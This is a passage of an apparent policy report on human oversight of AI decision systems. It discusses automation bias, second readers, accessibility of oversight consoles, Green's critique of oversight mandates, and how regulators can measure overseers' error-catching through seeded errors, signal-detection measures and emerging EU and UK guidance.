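If two recruiters each miss 30% of the wrong scores and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of the wrong scores will get past both. The benefit shrinks if they miss the same ones, which is likely if both see the AI's score before they form a view. In a 2008 review of breast-screening studies, Paul Taylor and Henry Potts found that adding a second human reader, with a procedure for settling disagreements, raised the odds of finding a cancer by 8% and reduced the odds of calling a woman back for more tests by 6%. Giving a single reader the computer aids of the time did not clearly improve detection, and it led to more recalls.

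A second reader nearly doubles the staff time, and each reader may rely on the other. In a 2018 experiment, Dietlind Cymek found that people checked an automatic system less when they believed a partner was checking it too. An employer can reduce this risk by hiding the first reader's answer from the second and recording each person's results separately.

Regular practice without the AI is the usual proposal for preserving skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. A 2014 simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues suggests that pilots should also practise the mental tasks of flying. The 16 airline pilots tested had kept their hands-on skills fairly well through years of automation, but many had trouble tracking the aircraft's position without the map display and recognising failed instruments. The recruiter's equivalent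 would be deciding whom to interview from the CVs alone, because just operating the software wouldn't exercise her judgement.

Practice days deprive patients or applicants of the software's help, and they may not be enough to preserve overseers' skills. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still worked without AI on some days, so if the software caused their decline, those unplanned days did not prevent it. Planned practice with feedback might do better, but it has not yet been shown to keep overseers good at catching an AI's errors.

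No single overseer has the knowledge to catch every error. A radiologist can recognise a wrong diagnosis, while a developer can see that the error rate has risen since the hospital bought a new scanner. Gaube and colleagues propose layered oversight, which would combine what different overseers know and give each of them explicit tasks. Without clear tasks, the radiologist and the developer might each assume that the other is dealing with the problem. The proposal includes no measurement of how many more errors layered oversight catches.

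### What overseers asked for

Few of these remedies came from overseers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* asked 12 people, eight women and four men aged 20 to 32, to design the screen they would want. They were in four groups of three. Two groups were computer science students with marking experience, and two were psychology researchers, mostly doctoral students.

The participants first oversaw an AI system that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by marking everything again, then realised they couldn't finish. Several felt frustrated, bored or useless. They found it more satisfying to look for a particular kind of problem, such as a student whom the AI had wrongly failed.

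In a second session, the groups built paper models of a better screen. The researchers combined their ideas with a theory of what makes work satisfying and produced 12 points for designers to consider:

| Quality of the work | Points to consider |
|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding the overseer's role; feedback on progress and effects |
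| Autonomy | Choice of when to act; choice of how to monitor and intervene |
| Relationships | Contact with other overseers; connection to the people affected; the overseer's relationship with the AI |
| Tolerable demands | Avoiding overload; avoiding conflicts between roles |

In their solutions, two groups of participants left out the button for accepting each mark because it tempted them to mark every test again. One group separated finding errors from correcting them for a similar reason. Another wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers, which would have made the work less lonely.

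The researchers warn that these aims can conflict. A friendly, human-like AI might make the job more pleasant but also lead the overseer to trust it too much. Showing overseers how many tests they have not checked might inform them or overwhelm them. One participant felt bad about taking points away from students. A screen that highlights students just below the pass mark would suit that participant, but it would also lead the overseer to correct harsh marking more often than generous marking.

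The researchers did not measure how many errors participants caught, and nobody has yet tested whether the 12 considerations improve detection. Participants asked for confidence scores and explanations, which have both performed poorly in experiments. The study is better evidence of what makes oversight unpleasant than of what makes it accurate. The researchers also did not report whether any participant was disabled, and 20 minutes is too short to show what a full day of this work is like.

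### Alerts and layouts for different people

Alerts that use sight, sound and touch are the accessibility measure most likely to help everybody. In 2006 Jennifer Burke and colleagues combined 43 studies that compared visual signals alone with visual signals accompanied by sound or vibration. The added signal made people faster and improved their overall scores, but it did not reduce their error rates. Vibration helped most when people had several tasks and a heavy workload, as a dispatcher on the telephone does. A second signal can therefore bring an overseer to the screen sooner, but she still has to judge correctly what she sees.

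Adding signals can also cause problems. A rapidly flashing light that alerts a deaf operator could trigger a seizure in a colleague with photosensitive epilepsy, and constant vibration may distract someone with ADHD. Each person should therefore be able to choose her own signals, as long as at least one she can perceive always stays on.

Adjustable layouts have helped some users considerably. In 2008 Krzysztof Gajos and colleagues built software that measured how a person moved a pointer and then generated a screen to suit them. People with motor impairments worked 26% faster and made 73% fewer errors with these screens than with the standard ones. The study was small and used ordinary office software. In a shared control room, the layout would have to change when the next operator logs in, or she might look for the stop button in the wrong place.

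Disabled workers who try a product before their employer signs the contract can find problems that a checklist misses. In 2012 Christopher Power and colleagues had 32 blind people use 16 websites. The participants met 1,383 problems, and the accessibility guidelines of the time covered only about half of them. An employer could give blind, deaf and other disabled staff real cases and ask them to find and override an error. It should pay them for their time. One blind employee's approval doesn't prove that the tool works for every blind person.

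Non-disabled overseers may benefit as well. In 2016 Sven Schmutz and colleagues gave 61 people without disabilities versions of a website that differed in accessibility, and those using the version that met level AA performed better. The result supports accessible design in general, but the participants were searching a website, not overseeing an AI system. There is still no direct evidence that an accessible console helps anyone catch more of an AI system's errors.

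### Green's case against relying on oversight

Better shifts and screens make sense only if oversight is worth improving. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) doubts that lawmakers should rely on it at all. He argues that most evidence shows people cannot do what these policies require of them. Requiring human review then makes a faulty system look safe, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt.

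Green's main example is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis*. The court let judges consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score at sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and needs to be good enough for that use if it does. Relying on the judge's discretion made the tool acceptable to the court but did not make it more accurate.

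Green also argues that oversight policies shift blame onto the people who use the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed careless investigators. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, the people who chose to use such a system bore more of the responsibility.

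He accepts that training and design might help, and he thinks it is promising to have people make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. But he gives reasons to doubt that these changes can fully solve the problem. Judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one's own. Policies also require both the consistency of a rule and the flexibility of human discretion, without specifying which takes priority. And if a system violates people's rights even when it is accurate, good oversight makes it harder to argue that nobody should use it.

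Green would assume that human oversight doesn't work unless an agency proves otherwise, but he doesn't want agencies to let algorithms decide alone. He proposes that the agency first justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show evidence that people can oversee it. Developers would run tests with ordinary people, then with the professionals who will use the algorithm, and the agency would keep monitoring afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system.

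### Why imperfect review may still be worth having

Defenders of oversight can reply that a reviewer who misses many errors still catches some. In the knee experiment, clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone, and staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. If an agency is going to use a system anyway, removing these reviewers would leave more errors uncorrected.

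That reply is incomplete, because an overseer can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong, the recruiter corrects 40% of them, or 20, and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. If she also overrides 1% of the 950 correct scores, she spoils about ten, and her review still helps overall. If she overrides 3%, she spoils about 29, and her review does harm overall. The break-even point is about 2%. If only five scores in 1,000 are wrong and she still corrects 40% of them, it falls to 0.2%, so with a more accurate system she can wrongly override far fewer scores before her review does harm.

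Green cites studies in which people, including judges, overrode algorithms in harmful ways. The knee experiment suggests that human review can also help. Whether it does therefore depends on the system, the overseer and the task. This supports Green's demand for evidence in each case more than his general presumption that oversight fails.

Another defence of oversight is that it gives the people affected by a decision someone who can answer to them. A rejected applicant can ask a recruiter for reasons and tell her something the software could not know. An official who must sign a decision can be called on to explain it. This is valuable even if the official is no more accurate than the machine. But the person who answers needs the power to change the result. The staff behind Robodebt could speak to welfare recipients but had little real authority to cancel a debt.

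Green's proposal could also delay useful systems. While an agency gathers evidence, people still depend on human decisions that may be worse than the system's. Laboratory tests may not predict how staff will behave after a year, and a provider may update the model before the tests end. A small town can't run a trial as large as Sweden's, though several towns could share one.

The burden of proof could therefore vary with the stakes, and an agency should say what it expects of its overseers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to get better results than either the human or the AI could alone. Evidence that staff can take over after a breakdown doesn't show that they can spot a wrong score. To show that, the agency would have to measure how many errors they catch, for example by placing known mistakes among real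 cases.

Green's warning matters most for rules like California's, which exempt a business whose reviewer is sufficiently involved. Her review then replaces the law's other protections, so the business should have evidence that she catches errors.

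## How can a regulator tell whether an overseer can do the job?

A regulator who wants evidence that an overseer catches errors can inspect the oversight arrangements or measure the results. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments.

### Checklists and tests

To make a checklist, an auditor turns Article 14 into true-or-false statements, such as that the system has a stop button, that the overseer has had adequate training, and that someone has told her about automation bias. Checking these is quick and works the same way at every company. But Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation could pass without reducing the risk. For example, the recruiter may have attended every training session and still miss half of the wrong scores.

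More detailed questions only partly solve this. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes questions about how often monitoring takes place and whether more than one person oversees each case. An employer can truthfully answer that two people look at every ranking, even if both always follow it. An auditor could also keep adding questions about skills or shift lengths indefinitely.

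In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two kinds of explanation. The test provides direct evidence but needs people trained in experimental methods, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Someone also has to decide whether to repeat it after every software update or change of staff.

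Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a regulator would then never test an arrangement that looks perfect on paper. It could instead require tests, whatever the checklist shows, wherever a missed error could kill someone, as in the ambulance service.

Both methods depend on agreement about what an error is. A tester can check whether an applicant has a forklift licence, but fairness has several definitions, and a system cannot satisfy them all at once. Baum and Laux add that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", so a regulator who sets a pass mark is partly making a value judgement. Langer and colleagues warn that, without any testable standard, a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

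### Why the override rate misleads

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that an overseer rejects or changes. Suppose the ranking tool produces 1,000 scores, of which 50 are wrong. One recruiter overrides exactly those 50, and a second overrides 50 correct scores instead. If overriding a wrong score always corrects it and overriding a correct score always spoils it, the results are:

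| | First recruiter | Second recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of errors caught | 100% | 0% |
| Share of correct scores overridden | 0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong scores after review | 0 | 100 |

The second recruiter has doubled the number of wrong scores, but her override rate is the same as her colleague's. A manager who set a 5% target would be satisfied with both, and would give anyone below the target a reason to reject scores at random. A sudden drop in the override rate can still be a useful warning that people may have stopped checking, though it may also mean that the provider has improved the tool.

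### Skill and readiness to intervene

A regulator therefore needs two measures, the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs wrongly overridden. Neither is enough alone, since an overseer who rejects everything catches every error. As in the vigilance experiments, signal detection theory can use them to separate an overseer's skill (her sensitivity, d′) from her readiness to intervene (her threshold):

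d′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct outputs overridden)

*z* converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so *z* of 50% is 0 and *z* of 84% is about 1. Her threshold is −*z*(share of correct outputs overridden).

| Recruiter | Errors caught | Correct scores overridden | Skill (d′) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| B | 84% | 12% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
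| C | 70% | 0.5% | 3.1 | 2.6 |

B catches more errors than A because she intervenes more readily, not because she is better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Her manager might change how readily she intervenes by giving her different instructions. C is more skilled than either. To bring A up to C's level, the employer would probably have to give A better training, more time or a clearer screen.

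Out of 1,000 scores with 50 errors, A would miss 15 errors and spoil about 48 correct scores, leaving about 63 wrong scores, compared with 50 if nobody had reviewed them. B would miss eight errors and spoil 114 correct scores, leaving 122 wrong. But B's approach could suit an ambulance dispatcher, if missing an urgent call is at least ten times as bad as wrongly moving a caller up the queue. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues propose comparing a system's performance with and without oversight, which would show whether the review helps.

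The formula assumes that the evidence varies as much for errors as for correct outputs, which may not be true, and it gives no finite value for a perfect record. A regulator should therefore look at the two shares as well as d′.

### Seeded errors

In ordinary work, nobody has a complete list of the wrong outputs, so nobody can calculate either share. An auditor could re-examine some past decisions, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends sampling the decision logs, with 10% as an example. If 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong, a 10% sample contains about five errors, too few to judge an overseer by.

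A tester can avoid this problem with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases. Airports have done this for years with a technique called threat image projection. While a screener checks luggage, the software occasionally adds a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the software then shows her that the weapon was artificial. It also notifies her if she misses it. The airport learns how she performs during real work, and she gets the feedback that the hiring and lending professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment said they lacked.

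AESIA, the Spanish agency, recommends a similar "forced error" mode for high-risk AI. The provider builds it, and the deployer uses it to test and train staff. In AESIA's example, an AI system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose. The doctor has to notice the mistake, mark it and enter the right dose, so the exercise tests whether she can correct an error as well as detect it.

The tester also needs cases where the AI's output is known to be correct. Otherwise the test can't measure wrongful overrides, and recruiter B would look better than recruiter C.

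### How many errors a test needs

Suppose the recruiter catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%, so the result is compatible with a recruiter who misses half the errors and with one who misses fewer than a fifth.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% | 6 |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | 28 |
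| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% | 111 |

The last column assumes that she checks 72 applicants a day and that one case in 20 is a seeded error.

A pass mark can make a small test look more precise than it is. If the employer requires recruiters to catch 15 out of 20 errors, a recruiter who catches 80% in the long run will fail about one time in five. In 2005 Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger studied the use of projected threat images to assess individual airport screeners. They recommended pooling results over time and using a large, representative set of images, because some threats are much harder to see than others.

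A regulator can estimate how many errors a department catches sooner than it can for one person. If ten recruiters each receive 20 planted errors and together catch 140 of the 200, the 95% confidence interval for the department's catch rate is about 63% to 76%, or somewhat wider if the recruiters differ a lot from one another.

### Realistic and safe tests

If a test uses obvious mistakes, the overseer will seem more capable than they are. It is better to use mistakes the system has made, though these include only the kinds somebody has already found. A tester who believed Robodebt's averaging method was sound would never have planted an averaging error. Some faults also don't show up in any single case. If a tool scores women slightly lower, a recruiter can't see this in one CV, so the tester has to plant a pattern across hundreds of applicants and test whoever compares the groups.

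AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because in live use they could lead to real ones. The EDPS checklist is more permissive and recommends introducing anomalies regularly whenever this is possible "without adversely affecting operator performance or impacting individuals". The airport method is fairly safe because the weapon exists only on the screen. A hiring department could add fictional applicants, since rejecting them harms nobody. A false insulin dose is far more dangerous, because one software fault could send it to a patient. Live tests would also be risky for an ambulance service, since a dispatcher busy with a fictional caller may keep a real one waiting. The service could replay old calls in a simulator instead.

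Seeding also makes errors more common in the test than at work, so the low-prevalence effect can inflate the overseer's catch rate. If one score in ten is wrong in the test but only one in 100 at work, Wolfe's luggage figures suggest that an overseer would catch 84% of errors in the test and 70% at work. The tester could seed only one error per 100 cases, but collecting results on 100 seeded errors would then take about 139 working days. Or the employer could keep seeding permanently, so that the test and the job have the same error rate. Overseers would probably catch more real errors too, but they would spend part of each day on fictional cases, and they might override more correct outputs or dismiss a real emergency as a test.

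### Who takes the test

A provider could get impressive results by testing rested experts at a quiet desk. Those results would be weak evidence of how well a dispatcher could oversee the system at 4 a.m. while talking to a caller, or how well a recruiter could oversee it using a screen reader.

An average can also hide a complete failure. Suppose 19 sighted recruiters each catch 88% of the seeded errors, and one blind recruiter catches 20% because the ranking table is unlabelled. The average is still about 85%. A representative test would therefore include:

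- newcomers as well as experienced staff, and people who work nights;
- cases from the end of a shift as well as the start;
- the normal caseload, with its usual alarms and interruptions;
- several disabled overseers, using their own assistive technology and any accommodations they have at work;
- the same power to override, and the same paperwork afterwards, as in the real job.

The provider can do some of this testing before selling the system, but only the employer can test overseers under its own shifts and caseloads. Both should repeat the test when something important changes. The EDPS checklist includes re-evaluating oversight whenever the system is updated, because an update can make earlier training obsolete.

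The tester also has to find out why an overseer missed an error. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. A blind recruiter whose screen reader never announced the score did not have the information, so she missed the errors because of a fault in the tool. The tester could confirm this by testing her again on a labelled version of the table with comparable errors. If she then catches 85% of them, the employer has no reason to doubt her judgement.

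### The risks of measuring individuals

An employer that records how many errors each overseer catches is collecting sensitive information. A sudden fall in one person's results could reveal an illness, a change of medication or trouble at home. Under the GDPR, the employer needs a legal basis for collecting the data and may not freely reuse it for other purposes. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, generally has a say before an employer introduces technology to monitor performance. If the employer uses an AI system to evaluate the overseers, that system may be high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act and need human oversight too.

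Testing can also exclude disabled workers. A time limit based on how fast sighted staff work would put screen-reader users at a disadvantage, and the employer might have to justify it or adjust it as a reasonable accommodation. Publishing separate results for disabled staff could help expose inaccessible tools, but if only one overseer is deaf, a separate result for deaf staff would reveal that person's score.

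The employer can reduce these risks by giving individual results only to the overseer herself and using pooled results to change caseloads, training and screens. But if one dispatcher repeatedly misses urgent calls, a supervisor has to know. The supervisor should then check the tools and working conditions before blaming the dispatcher. The EDPS similarly advises that failures should lead to a review of the whole system and "not scapegoating".

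### Standards and guidance in late 2026

No binding EU document yet specifies how companies should prove that their overseers are effective. In 2025, AESIA's guide named a draft standard that the standards bodies have since split up. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* describes part 1 as covering only logging, and human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3.

Germany's standards institute, DIN, published that draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft's table of contents has headings on "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict" and "Testing for automation bias", so the standard may fill some of the gaps in Article 14. The clause on testing seems to be short, since the clauses before and after it begin on the same page. No heading mentions accessibility or disability. The presumption of compliance will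 apply only once the Commission has cited the finished standard in the Official Journal.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). ISO/IEC's international *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) was open for comment as a draft until February 2026, but following it would not create a presumption of compliance with EU law.

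In May 2026 the European Commission left guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements for later. It has also consulted on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that some deployers must carry out (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Article 27 of the AI Act requires these assessments to describe how the deployer implements human oversight, but not to measure how well it works.

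The EDPS checklist comes closest of the European documents to covering both kinds of evidence. It includes the error detection rate, reaction times, a maximum workload per shift, and usability and accessibility tests with "representative operators". But it is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, and the EDPS says it is not a formal test of compliance. AESIA's guide recommends testing overseers with forced errors, but it isn't binding either.

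In March, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, issued draft guidance titled *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, token review is not enough under the draft, and a reviewer should have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to override it. In an example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruiter goes through every score and profile, can consult the CVs and makes the final decision. Her involvement is enough to take the employer outside the rules on automated decisions, regardless of how many of the tool's errors she misses. The March guidance was still not final on 13 November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) called it "forthcoming".

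### Proving capability with a promise to pay

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, doubts that outsiders can verify human oversight. His example is companies that sell expert work produced with AI and promise that a capable person oversees it. The client sees the finished work but can't tell whether that person could have fixed it if the AI had failed. The person's skill also fades fastest when the AI is good. Bauer thinks a regulator can't verify that skill any better than the client can. The regulator can see that the company appointed and trained someone, but he calls such procedure "a poor proxy" for capability.

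Bauer argues that a company can prove its capability only by promising to pay if the work fails, because the promise would be too expensive for a company without capable people. The payment must be at least the client's loss divided by the probability that the client can establish the failure. If the loss is €100,000 and the client could establish 80% of failures, the company must promise at least €125,000. But if the client checks the work with an AI built on the same model as the company's, both systems may make the same mistakes. If that halves the probability to 40%, the minimum payment rises to €250,000. The company must be able to afford this sum, and a court must be willing to enforce a payment of two and a half times the loss. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human capability as a reason to enforce such a payment.

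His criticism of procedure applies well to checklists. His comparison between regulators and clients is weaker, however, because a regulator with the power to order a test could watch the company's own staff handle seeded errors. A promise to pay is also ambiguous evidence, since a company might offer it because its AI seldom fails or because an insurer bears the cost. The promise also compensates only the client who signed the contract, so if the retail chain had one from its software provider, an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected would receive nothing from it.
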